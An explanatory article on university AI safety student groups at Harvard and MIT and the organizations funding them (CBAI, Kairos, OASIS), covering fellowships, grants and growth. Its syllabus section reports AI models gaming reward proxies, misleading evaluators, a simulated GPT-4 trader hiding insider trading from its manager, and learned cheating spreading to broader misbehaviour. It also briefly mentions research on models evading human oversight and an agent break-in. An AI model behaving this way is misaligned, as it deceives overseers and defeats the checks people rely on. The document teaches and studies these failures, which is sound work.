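# University AI safety groups and the bodies that support them: CBAI, Kairos and OASIS

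## The first groups at Harvard and MIT, and how an intro fellowship works

An AI safety group is a student organization at a university that teaches AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and helps its members enter the field. Students at Harvard and MIT set up two of the early ones in 2022, and students at about a hundred other universities have run groups since. Much of their work is field-building, which is meant to bring more capable people into a field rather than to do its research. Several outside bodies support the groups. The nonprofit Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) backs those at Harvard and MIT. Kairos, also a nonprofit, funds and mentors organizers at many universities, and OASIS is a series of short in-person workshops for those organizers.

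Most newcomers start with an intro fellowship, which is normally an unpaid course lasting several weeks, in which small groups discuss readings with a facilitator. People who finish it can apply to become members. The usual next steps are a research fellowship, in which participants carry out a project under a mentor, often with a stipend, and then a job at an AI company, a research nonprofit or a government body.

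In 2022, organizers argued for reaching students because few people worked on AI safety, most students had never heard of it, including most of those interested in AI, and students were still choosing their careers. Gabriel Wu, a Harvard undergraduate who had expected to end up in academia, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) that a fellow student, Naomi Bashkansky, told him he had a duty to try because he was one of the few people able to make a difference. Wu went on to direct the Harvard group. He and Bashkansky also thought that university courses struggled to keep pace with the field, which left a student group something to teach. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, invited student groups to apply for grants, and people from the foundation came as guests to the Harvard and MIT groups' first retreats.

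### From one reading circle to two organizations

Alexander "Xander" Davies founded the Harvard group in spring 2022 as an undergraduate. He had begun doing machine learning research and come across the argument that increasingly powerful AI might endanger humanity. In March 2023 he told The Harvard Crimson that he had wanted "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had". The group was first called the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), but by March 2024 it had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).

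The group started small. Members met once a week over dinner, read papers in silence for about half the meeting and then discussed them. Davies invited people who were considering a career in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He already knew many of them because students had spent the previous semester running dinners and reading groups on existential risk.

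In the autumn this circle of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew into two organizations, AISST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Their organizers described the three months in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which they posted in late 2022. One of them credited Davies with good judgment in building both groups. At Harvard his deputy was Max Nadeau, and other people ran the individual programmes:

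| Programme, autumn 2022 | Organizer | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Intro fellowship | Sam Marks | Over 230 applicants; about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups; about 60 still attending at the time of the post |
| Two AI governance fellowships | – | 15 participants at the start, 14 continuing |
| Research Fellows programme | Oam Patel | 20 students, each with a mentor |
| Science of Deep Learning reading group (MAIA) | Eric Michaud | About 8 active participants |
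| Two retreats | Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan | 85 different people, guests and mentors included |

The organizers had meant to spend more of the term on machine learning skills and research, but the intro fellowship took up most of it because they got more good applicants than they expected. By the time they wrote, more than half of those who enrolled in the fellowship had stopped coming. The governance fellowships kept nearly everyone, though a commenter who hoped to copy the model at Stanford suspected that these participants were already interested in AI governance. The comparison is also weak because the governance fellowships had only 15 people, while the intro fellowship had 130.

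The organizers put outreach first among the things that worked. They advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They pitched alignment first as an interesting technical problem and second as an extremely important one. One organizer warned in a reply under the post that such a pitch also attracts people who are excited about AI but indifferent to safety, and that a group can end up teaching machine learning to students who go on to make AI more powerful. Spending several weeks on safety before the technical material gives those students a chance to drop out early.

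They also credited the office near Harvard's campus and the quality of their facilitators. Most facilitators were PhD students, and all but one had done research on their group's topic. More than a dozen organizers spent over ten hours a week on this work, several of them close to full time, and they warned that smaller groups would not have that capacity.

MIT's programmes lost many more participants than Harvard's. The organizers offered four possible reasons: MAIA had no office and met in scattered classrooms, it started later in the term, fewer friends joined together, and MIT students may dislike reading groups. Because MIT differed from Harvard in all of these at once, the autumn's figures cannot show how much each one mattered.

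The other main regret was running too many introductory activities. Students who already knew the basics had little to do, especially at MIT, where advanced meetings began only late in the term. The research programme did not start until late October, so most of its students did little research. An organizer guessed that it had six to ten projects and was valuable mostly for teaching research skills. Many participants in the intro course liked the recent work on interpretability best, which tries to understand what goes on inside a neural network, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

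### Inside an intro fellowship

Marks and the other organizers adapted their course from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In Ngo's format, participants read at home and met for an hour and a half a week. The Harvard and MIT organizers moved all the reading into the meeting and lengthened the meeting to two hours. The first run took ten weeks, but they later published an eight-week version, and both groups still use that length.

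MAIA's course is open to anyone, with preference for MIT students, and requires no background in machine learning. For autumn 2026, applications closed on September 23 and the course began the following week, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*. AISST runs separate technical and policy courses, and a student can take both. For the technical course, AISST expects applicants to know what deep neural networks and reinforcement learning are, according to its spring 2026 call, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The group says there that it has had over a hundred applicants a semester in the past and accepted about half.

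During term, each MAIA section has about ten participants and two facilitators, who are members with AI safety research experience. Sections also averaged ten in autumn 2022, when the Stanford commenter wondered whether groups that large had driven people away. The summer course is online, with around six people and one facilitator. AISST may sort its applicants into cohorts by previous experience.

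Both groups meet once a week for two hours, provide a meal and set no homework. Marks and Davies described the routine in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. Everyone reads the first text in silence and discusses it, and then the group moves on to the second. Slow readers need about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so the facilitator prints extra texts for the fast ones to read while they wait. The facilitator also has to cut off long discussions to leave time for the later readings. Marks and Davies had tried assigning the readings as homework in spring 2022 and thought that people understood the texts better when they read them during the meeting, perhaps because nobody was rushing through them beforehand. The format suits groups that meet in person, but for its online sections in summer 2025, AISST went back to an hour of reading in advance and an hour of discussion, according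 to *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*.

Participants liked the first course, giving the Harvard reading groups 8.6 out of 10. When asked how far they were considering a career in AI safety, their average answer rose from 4.7 before the course to 7.4 after it. Marks and Davies cautioned that part of the rise was probably due to selection, because about 40% of participants left along the way, and only about 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second. A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain the whole rise. If the 65% refers to people who stayed, those who answered the second survey were about 39% of the original class. If their interest had been 7.4 from the start, the other 61% would have needed a starting average of only about 3 for the class average to be 4.7, which is quite plausible. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether participants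 became more interested or the less interested ones left.

**Topics.** The summer 2026 syllabus, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. The eight weeks then run as follows:

1. Trends in AI progress, and timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI with transformative effects will arrive
2. Outer alignment: whether the objective used in training matches the goal its designers had in mind
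3. Inner alignment: whether the trained system actually adopts that objective, or learns another one and perhaps hides it
4. Threat models, from bioterrorism and cyberwarfare to a gradual loss of human influence
5. Control and scalable oversight: how to supervise AI systems that may be untrustworthy or more capable than their supervisors
6. Interpretability and evaluations
7. Governance and legal liability
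8. Research and careers in AI safety

Interpretability, a favourite topic of the first participants, now comes in week six of eight. That is an earlier week than in 2022, but about as far through the course. Two of their other favourites, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, come up in weeks two and three.

MAIA's *Week 2*, for example, covers training on proxies. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it on something measurable that stands in for the real goal. By the end of the session, participants should be able to explain how the proxy differs from the goal, describe how systems exploit the difference, and judge how far current training methods reduce it.

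The first of the four core readings is a 2020 Google DeepMind article on specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written without doing what its designers intended. For example, researchers who wanted a simulated robot to stack one block on another rewarded it for the height of the block's underside, and the robot flipped the block over instead. The second is OpenAI's 2022 account of a partial remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on that prediction. This score is a better proxy for what the developers want, but a model can still exploit it. In the third reading, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could make a model better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were right without making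 them right more often. In the fourth, from 2023, the research organization Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated firm, where it used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Five more texts are recommended, including a 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research of how learning to cheat on training tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour.

AISST's policy course has the same format, but its past participants come from law, public policy and political science as well as technical fields. The questions in its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* for spring 2026 include whether to pause AI development, seek American dominance or develop AI cooperatively across borders; how liability law could encourage caution; and how well US export controls on computing hardware have worked. The readings can be very short. In a draft syllabus for summer 2025, AISST opened the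 first week with twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, a five-minute executive summary and an eight-minute article.

### From the course to a job

Membership is separate from the course. MAIA's membership application takes about an hour and has technical and non-technical parts, and its executive board decides case by case. Applicants need to have taken the intro course or have equivalent experience, and to live in the Boston area, but they don't have to study at MIT. AISST expects members to have completed one of its two courses and describes its bar as high. Members of both groups get 24-hour access to an office, weekly discussions of new research, and meetings with people who work in the field. MAIA also gives its members free computing power.

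MAIA and CBAI run a bootcamp called CAMBRIA outside term for those who lack the engineering skills. It assumes some Python and introductory linear algebra, and is meant to teach participants to replicate machine learning papers.

Several student leaders have gone on to research fellowships. Jay Chooi was helping to run AISST in autumn 2025, according to Chooi, Siwek and Wang. Chooi became a research fellow at MATS, a mentored research programme, and studied how AI models can influence one another while evading human oversight, according to Rhodes House's *Jay Chooi*. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Misha Gerovitch, a co-leader of MAIA, and Carson Ezell, AISST's policy research lead. CBAI also runs a research fellowship. One spring round offered $8,000 for ten weeks and workspace shared with AISST and MAIA, according to CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*.

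MAIA says its members and alumni have gone on to work at places including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, the evaluator METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Marks, who organized the first intro fellowship, is now a researcher at Anthropic. But he had research experience before he taught the course, so his career is poor evidence of what the course does for a beginner.

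### The two groups in 2026

In June 2026, Anna Krolik was MAIA's director, Nixon Hanna ran the intro fellowship, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark was faculty advisor. Krolik was still president in October. MAIA named Coefficient Giving as its funder and CBAI as the parent organization of both groups. At AISST, Wu was director and Nikola Jurković deputy director in 2024. Chooi, the organizer from autumn 2025, was due to graduate in May 2026, so the leadership has probably changed again.

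In October 2026 MAIA claimed more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, while its page in MIT's club directory listed 127 members that month. Some of the difference may come from members outside MIT, who have less reason to register there, but MAIA does not define "active". AISST reported 35 Harvard and MIT students in March 2023, about 60 students in March 2024, and about 95 in 2025, spread across Harvard College and the graduate schools.

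MAIA is a recognized MIT club and now has an office, which it lacked in its first term. AISST still meets in Harvard Square. When Harvard Magazine visited in March 2024, a philanthropic donor was paying for the group's room there, and Harvard had not yet officially recognized AISST.

The two groups still hold their retreats, a joint weekend workshop every semester for students, professors and professionals. CAIAC, Columbia University's AI safety group, attended the April 2025 retreat in Essex, Massachusetts, and met students from Boston University and Georgia Tech. Speakers came from OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and several universities, and Marks returned as a speaker from Anthropic.

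Both groups also count papers. In October 2026, MAIA reported 43 by its members and alumni. For the summer of 2024 alone, AISST (2024) reported more than 24 technical papers and governance works. Some are clearly about safety, such as Rowan Wang's work as an undergraduate on making language models resist attempts to extract harmful answers. Others are only loosely related to it, including three by a postdoctoral researcher, Claudio Mayrink Verdun, on the reliability of MRI scans. AISST acknowledged that many members arrive already able to do research, and much of the summer's work was done with collaborators at other institutions. The total therefore includes a good deal of work that AISST did not teach people to do.

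## CBAI: from student support to research fellowships, 2022 to 2026

In late 2022, as the Harvard and MIT groups finished a term with far more students than they had expected, four people founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit to support the groups. CBAI introduced its founders only by first name, as Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. The first two are Kuhan Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin, who had run the groups' retreats that autumn and later served as CBAI's officers. Xander is almost certainly Xander Davies, the founder of the Harvard group. Alexandra's surname is unconfirmed.

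The founders thought that undergraduates and graduate students could quickly begin useful work on AI safety, and that the Boston area needed more offices, advanced courses, events and jobs for them. CBAI started by supporting the two groups and running a winter bootcamp in machine learning. The bootcamp followed the curriculum of MLAB, a course by the nonprofit Redwood Research for people who want to work on alignment. The founders were also hiring full-time staff, including a co-director.

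### What CBAI does for AISST and MAIA

CBAI is the two groups' fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds and administers money for groups with no legal status of their own. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a page on a grant-search site, describes the arrangement as Model A, in which the sponsored group is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor receives the grants, signs the contracts, employs any staff and answers to the tax authorities for the spending. CBAI doesn't specialize in this service, but it invites other programmes with similar aims to apply.

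Before CBAI existed, the Harvard group's office money had to go through another charity. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended that the Centre for Effective Altruism receive $250,000 to fit out a temporary office for the group and pay a year's rent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Later office grants went to CBAI, including one that covered space for MAIA, which had no office in its first term.

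CBAI's staff also organize the retreats. In 2026 they held five per academic year in Essex, Massachusetts, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests, and CBAI wanted to hold eight retreats a year. It advertised for a *Workshops and Events Lead* to handle the venue, programme, speakers and feedback, and to organize monthly networking events for researchers and students in Cambridge.

Students keep control of their own groups' membership. At MAIA, the executive board decides on each applicant. The CBAI employee leads the selection of retreat participants, in collaboration with the two groups. CBAI hires its own staff and selects its own research fellows. Under Model A, CBAI also makes the final decision on spending, though it is unclear whether it has ever overruled the students on a purchase or a programme.

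Some people have also worked for both CBAI and the student groups. Claudio Mayrink Verdun is a research manager at CBAI, leads technical development at AISST and teaches machine learning at MAIA, according to his *mentorship* page. Carson Ezell, who has been AISST's policy research lead, became CBAI's treasurer in June 2024. This overlap can help staff learn quickly what the groups need, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who decided to run a given programme.

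### Who has run it

In 2024 the founders still held the top offices but did little of the daily work. CBAI's tax filing for that year, which Grantable summarizes, lists Jeyapragasan as president, Levin as secretary and Sam Marks, the organizer of the first intro fellowship, as a board member. Each worked one hour a week without pay. Annie Barnett, who was treasurer until June, worked 40 hours a week and received $38,440. Ezell, the next treasurer, worked five hours a week and received $8,143. By then Davies had moved to Britain, where he joined the founding team of the government's AI Safety Institute and led its work on attacking the safeguards of AI models. He began a PhD at Oxford in 2024, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*.

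In April 2026 CBAI's website listed Emre Yavuz as director of programs and Maite Abadia-Manthei as director of operations, with Levin and Marks on the board. A job advertisement from June, CBAI's *Fellowship Operations Associate*, describes a role working with the directors of programs and operations. It is unclear whether CBAI also had an executive director. Some charity databases still listed Jeyapragasan as president in 2026, based on the 2024 filing.

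### One main funder

Nearly all of CBAI's known income came from grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy described the purpose of these grants on its website. Some also appear on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, under the title *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
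| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; a student research programme at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including support for both student groups | Longterm Wiki |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of an office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
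| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | A three-day conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Longterm Wiki |
| 2025 | $350,000 | CBAI's summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |

Including another $78,000 for a workshop for university group organizers, these grants total about $3.7 million. About three quarters of that was for the student groups and for outreach and teaching at the two universities, and less than a tenth was for the research fellowship.

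Most of the money CBAI received from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation probably came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* lists the foundation as the largest payer in funders' tax filings, with $2.4 million in 2023 and 2024. The foundation administers money for other donors, and its payments closely follow Open Philanthropy's grants. It paid $550,000 in 2023, exactly the amount of the November grant. It paid $1,849,420 in 2024, about $67,000 more than the MAIA grant of December 2023 and the joint grant of October 2024 combined. The other two payers were Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

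The funders recorded $3.53 million in payments to CBAI over those two years, and CBAI reported $3.47 million in revenue. The difference may come from the funders and CBAI recording a payment in different years. CBAI thus had almost no other income, and a decision by one foundation could affect CBAI, AISST and MAIA together. But CBAI spent about $1.1 million in each of the two years and ended 2024 with $1.36 million in assets, enough to cover more than a year at that rate.

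### From bootcamps to research fellowships

For its first two years, CBAI mostly taught skills. After the winter bootcamp, it received $180,000 in 2024 for a cybersecurity bootcamp, according to the same funders' filings. Its current bootcamp, CAMBRIA, lasts three weeks and follows the curriculum of ARENA, a British programme that trains engineers for AI safety. Participants learn to build and train transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, then study reinforcement learning and interpretability. CBAI scheduled two rounds for 2026, in New York in July and Cambridge in August, with housing, meals and help with travel, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *Upcoming events*.

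CBAI's stated legal purpose shifted toward research. In the 2023 filing, reproduced in Lucido's *CAMBRIDGE BOSTON ALIGNMENT INITIATIVE INC*, the purpose was charitable and educational. An amended version, in Charity Navigator's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, adds scientific activities and "primarily conducting research". By 2026, CBAI's job advertisements described it as a nonprofit research organization.

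The first summer research fellowship followed in 2025. CBAI advertised it in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety* and a second round in *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* gives the terms of the third.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 30 |
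| Length | Two months | Ten weeks, from February 2 | Nine weeks, from June 8 |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided | Provided, in Harvard dormitories |
| Computing power | Provided | Up to $10,000 per fellow | Up to $10,000 per fellow |

In all three rounds, fellows work full time in Cambridge. In spring 2026, each fellow had one or two hours a week with a mentor from an institution such as Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. CBAI's own research managers, one for technical work and one for governance, support fellows between those meetings. They help debug experiments, find relevant literature and plan analysis, but leave the direction of the research to the fellow and the mentor, according to CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety*.

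The subjects for summer 2026 included interpretability, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), AI governance and the economics of advanced AI. Not every fellow has a technical background. Catherine Simons has a first degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and worked on free expression before starting a master's course in computing. As a CBAI fellow, she helps a group at MIT review ways to reduce the risks of AI, according to MIT's *Catherine Simons*.

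The first cohort of fellows, in summer 2025, produced a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretability and had papers accepted at ICLR. NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main machine learning conferences, but workshops usually accept shorter and less finished work than the conferences that host them. CBAI mentioned the NeurIPS acceptance when advertising the spring round, but not that it was at a workshop. Some fellows joined Goodfire, an interpretability company. CBAI also names Redwood Research as a destination in its job advertisement, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, in its spring call. It reports that fellows also started their own research group and presented their work to policymakers in Washington.

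CBAI doesn't say how many papers or jobs there were, so a handful of successful fellows could account for all of them. The only proportion it gives is that about half the cohort, at most seven or eight people, received funding to continue their research for one to four months. Somebody thought their projects worth continuing, but the extension is part of CBAI's own programme, so the funding isn't an outside judgment of the work.

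For 2026, CBAI planned to run fellowship rounds in autumn, spring and summer, double the number of fellows and quadruple its staff. The summer round offered twice as many places as the year before. CBAI was still hiring in June, but it is unclear how much its staff has grown.

The fellowships are expensive. If CBAI filled all 15 places in summer 2025, the $350,000 grant came to about $23,000 per fellow, including an $8,000 stipend and perhaps $5,000 for housing. For 30 fellows in summer 2026, stipends cost $300,000, and computing power could cost another $300,000. Even without meals and staff, that would be more than half of what CBAI spent in 2024. None of the grants in the table was for the 2026 rounds, so CBAI must have drawn on its reserves or on newer funding.

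### Who gets in

An intro fellowship requires little or no background and takes two hours a week. Most of AISST's past participants were at Harvard, ranging from undergraduates to postdocs. AISST says it occasionally accepts students from other Boston universities and also welcomes working professionals, especially in summer.

CBAI's research fellowship accepts undergraduates through to postdocs, as well as recent graduates, but research ability matters much more than career stage. In the spring 2026 round, applicants first filled in a general form. Depending on the mentor, they then answered a question about the project, did a test task or had their code checked. Those who passed had a 15-minute interview with CBAI and another with the mentor. A strong applicant could therefore be rejected because no mentor had a suitable project.

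Applicants must also be able to work full time in Cambridge and be legally allowed to work in the United States. International students can take part if their student visas allow practical training, but CBAI doesn't sponsor visas. Applicants don't have to study at Harvard or MIT, so a student who has just finished an intro fellowship at either university may be competing with doctoral students and postdocs from across the country. For many beginners, CAMBRIA or a project with a professor is a more realistic next step.

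CBAI also turned to academics who were already established in other fields. With FAR.AI, a nonprofit that conducts AI safety research, it scheduled a one-day workshop in Cambridge for September 28, 2026. They invited faculty, postdocs, PhD students and advanced early-career researchers, and others could apply to attend. The programme in *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* combined talks and panels with small-group discussions of open problems. The hosts hoped to attract economists and political scientists as well as computer scientists, and planned to make the workshop a recurring event. Participants would be allowed to repeat what they heard but not who had said it, and anything journalists heard would be off the record.

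## Support for organizers elsewhere: FSP, OASIS and Kairos, 2023 to 2026

Organizers outside Boston had no local nonprofit like CBAI. In 2023 their money came from Open Philanthropy, whose University Organizer Fellowship paid students to run groups and covered the groups' expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered advice through mentors, but its groups team worked almost entirely with student groups devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

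CEA tried out its mentorship scheme, the Organizer Support Program, on AI safety groups for two semesters. It then created a post to support these groups, which Agustín Covarrubias filled. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (2023), Covarrubias argued that they needed help that CEA's usual advice didn't cover, such as technical training and guidance that kept up with a fast-changing field. CEA's scheme was also publicly tied to effective altruism, a drawback if many future organizers came from outside the movement.

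Covarrubias planned to build the new service inside CEA and move it to an independent organization within about six months. The first month was for working with the Harvard, MIT and Stanford groups to learn what had and hadn't worked for them. Another early task was to build an online resource centre, because existing advice for organizers was scattered. Covarrubias thought one person working about a third of full-time hours could put together a basic version in two months. The resource centre now has dozens of articles.

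The mentorship scheme became the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP). An organizer worked online for at least three weeks with someone who had already run an AI safety group, and together they wrote a plan for the semester. Most organizers kept their mentor for the rest of the semester. According to Kairos, FSP supported organizers at more than 35 universities. The program gave them no money, so they still had to apply to Open Philanthropy for funding.

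### The OASIS workshops

Organizers could also meet in person at the OASIS workshops. The earliest on record was a small retreat in Berkeley where organizers of leading groups planned their semester. According to Covarrubias, the Berkeley research centre Constellation ran it in early February, apparently in 2023. About 15 organizers attended the third workshop, in August 2024, where they debated and voted on how to run a group. The fourth lasted three days in Berkeley in January 2025.

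By spring 2025 Kairos counted OASIS among the events it had run, and in October it listed OASIS as one of three flagship programmes. The meaning of the acronym is unclear. Kairos describes the participants as "top university organizers" but gives no criteria for choosing them.

CAIAC, the Columbia group, attended by invitation in August 2025. Its *News* (2025) lists 15 speakers, including Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy who had moved to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. At least three had been student organizers: Max Nadeau and Nikola Jurković, who had moved from the Harvard group to Open Philanthropy and METR respectively, and CBAI's Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had been an organizer at Stanford. Students running groups far from Boston or Berkeley may have found a few days with such people as useful as the planning sessions.

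CBAI likely paid for some of these workshops, though this is unconfirmed. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $38,220 to CBAI for "a multi-day workshop for AI university group organizers". It added $66,950 for the same purpose that December and $78,000 in 2024. The last grant could have covered the third OASIS or, if it came late in the year, the fourth. The grants' purpose and dates fit the workshops, but Open Philanthropy doesn't name OASIS in any of the three grant descriptions. Covarrubias also names Constellation as the organizer of the February workshop and doesn't mention CBAI.

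### Kairos replaces the funder's own programme

In mid-2024, Covarrubias and Neav Topaz founded Kairos, the independent organization that Covarrubias had planned at CEA. They announced it that October. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented it as the new home of FSP and of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. SPAR pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers for three-month projects on technical or governance questions, done remotely and part-time. The name Kairos is an ancient Greek word for the right moment to act.

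In spring 2025, during Kairos's first year, its two founders were still looking for a third employee, and the network of groups they supported had about 50 members. Both founders were co-directors at the end of 2025, and Topaz was still a co-director in September 2026.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos. It had already passed its effective altruism groups to CEA because it wanted to make fewer small grants itself, but it had not seen a clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups until then. Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups were extremely valuable, and that Kairos was better placed to give organizers the more active support that had benefited them in the past.

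Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one programme, Pathfinder, which replaced both FSP and the University Organizer Fellowship. Organizers now needed only one application for both, but they also became more dependent on one decision by Kairos. By September 2026 Kairos was providing most of the support that university groups received, so a group it turned down had few other sources of help.

### How Pathfinder works

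Pathfinder is open to undergraduate and graduate students anywhere in the world who help lead an AI safety group or plan to found one. The group can focus on technical safety, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Applicants need to know enough to explain the main risks of AI to a beginner, according to Topaz. Kairos expected to be about as selective as Open Philanthropy had been, with slightly different criteria. Effective altruism groups still have to apply to CEA.

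Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor, who has usually organized a group for at least a year. As in FSP, the mentor comments on the fellow's plans and helps with problems as they come up. A student at Durham University described getting feedback at every stage of a new activity, from the first idea through publicity to evaluation. An organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil thought that the group there would not exist without the programme. Kairos chose both comments for the Pathfinder Fellowship website, so they show the mentoring at its best.

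Fellows can also apply to Kairos for money for their group's activities, such as computing power, events with outside speakers, and pizza. Graduate students can apply for a stipend for the time they spend on the group, but Kairos doesn't mention one for undergraduates. When Pathfinder began, Kairos hadn't decided how to pay these stipends. One option was for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and administration for other projects, to hire the graduate students as contractors or employees.

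BERI also holds the expense money, as fiscal sponsor for groups that need one. Organizers get a payment card with a spending cap. Under the old fellowship, the money went into students' own bank accounts, which could complicate their taxes and made spending harder to track, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

Fellows also get workshops on topics like campus recruiting and involving graduate students, and can talk to other organizers on Slack. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant instead. Applications are open all year, and the grants cover a group's general budget or a single event such as a hackathon. Kairos says the application process is much like the one for the old fellowship.

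### How far it has grown

Pathfinder's first round, in autumn 2025, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. By that October, Kairos had granted more than $1.4 million. A year later it reported that the programme had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. The figure of 15 must date from FSP, since Pathfinder was already much larger in its first round.

| | Staff | Organizers in a round | Groups in the network |
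|---|---|---|---|
| Early FSP rounds | – | 15 | – |
| Spring 2025 | 2 | – | About 50 |
| Autumn 2025 | 3 (in January 2026) | 65 | Nearly 100 |
| September 2026 | 12 | Over 100 | Nearly 100 |

Some of the growth in 2025 probably came from the handover, because groups that Open Philanthropy had been funding directly now had to go to Kairos, whether or not they wanted a mentor. Kairos also claimed to have incubated more than 40 groups by autumn 2025, but didn't say what that involved. It gave the number of groups worldwide as "nearly 100" in both October 2025 and September 2026. Unless Kairos didn't update the figure, the number of groups barely changed between those dates, and the growth came mostly from supporting more organizers at universities that already had a group.

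### Fifty million dollars

Kairos's early grants included $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups, according to Good Ventures, and $195,000 for general support in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026). Together they come to less than the $1.4 million that Kairos had passed on to groups by October, and Kairos also had to cover salaries and the cost of SPAR. It must have had other funding, and the obvious source is Open Philanthropy, which had just handed over its programme.

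In early September 2026, Kairos (2026) announced a much larger grant of $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is $25 million a year, more than twenty times what CBAI spent in 2024. Kairos called it one of the funder's largest commitments so far to AI safety field-building. It also thanked the funder's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans, so the grant is weaker evidence of the plans' merit than one from an uninvolved funder would be.

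That strategy had changed in February 2026. Until then Kairos, with a staff of three, had favoured programmes that could take on many more people at little extra cost. It now wanted a larger staff and a wider range of projects, because more funding was available and it had come to believe that the field lacked generalists, people who can run organizations, events and projects, more than it lacked researchers. Rising interest was also a reason. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of good ones rose too. Applicants often said they had become interested because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

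The most important change for student groups is that Kairos now expects its most promising participants to start making a difference in five to nine months, rather than one to three years. It had worried that students would take too long to become useful if transformative AI arrived soon. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some students to drop out of university to work on AI safety. The estimate covers perhaps the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows and the top 10% of SPAR participants, though Kairos admits that this subset is hard to define precisely. If participants look promising partly because they move quickly into jobs, the estimate will be too optimistic even for this subset. It also doesn't cover the typical fellow, who may simply finish a degree.

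Kairos is building a team to support university groups. It plans to start groups at more top universities, support more student-run events, and pay regional organizers who would each serve several groups. It also wants to set up residencies in which organizers learn from other groups and help them. Its job advertisement *Head of Groups* (2026) gives a budget of $9.5 million over two years for supporting groups, which is about a fifth of the $50 million if it is part of that sum. Shared equally among 100 groups, the $9.5 million would come to $47,500 a year each. The October 2024 grant to the two Boston groups, AISST and MAIA, came to about twelve times as much per group, though it may have been meant to last longer than a year.

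**Workshops.** In November 2025 Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, which runs short workshops in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley to interest students in careers in AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos now considers such workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety to switch to working on it full time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, and wants to add workshops for mid-career people and more specialized audiences.

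Programmes often learn who their best participants are but have no good way to tell one another or potential employers. Kairos is therefore testing Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants, with several other organizations in the United States. People can see everything in their own profile, add to it, or leave the database at any time. Kairos wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates. If it does, opting out could put people at a disadvantage, and a poor assessment from one programme could count against a student at many others.

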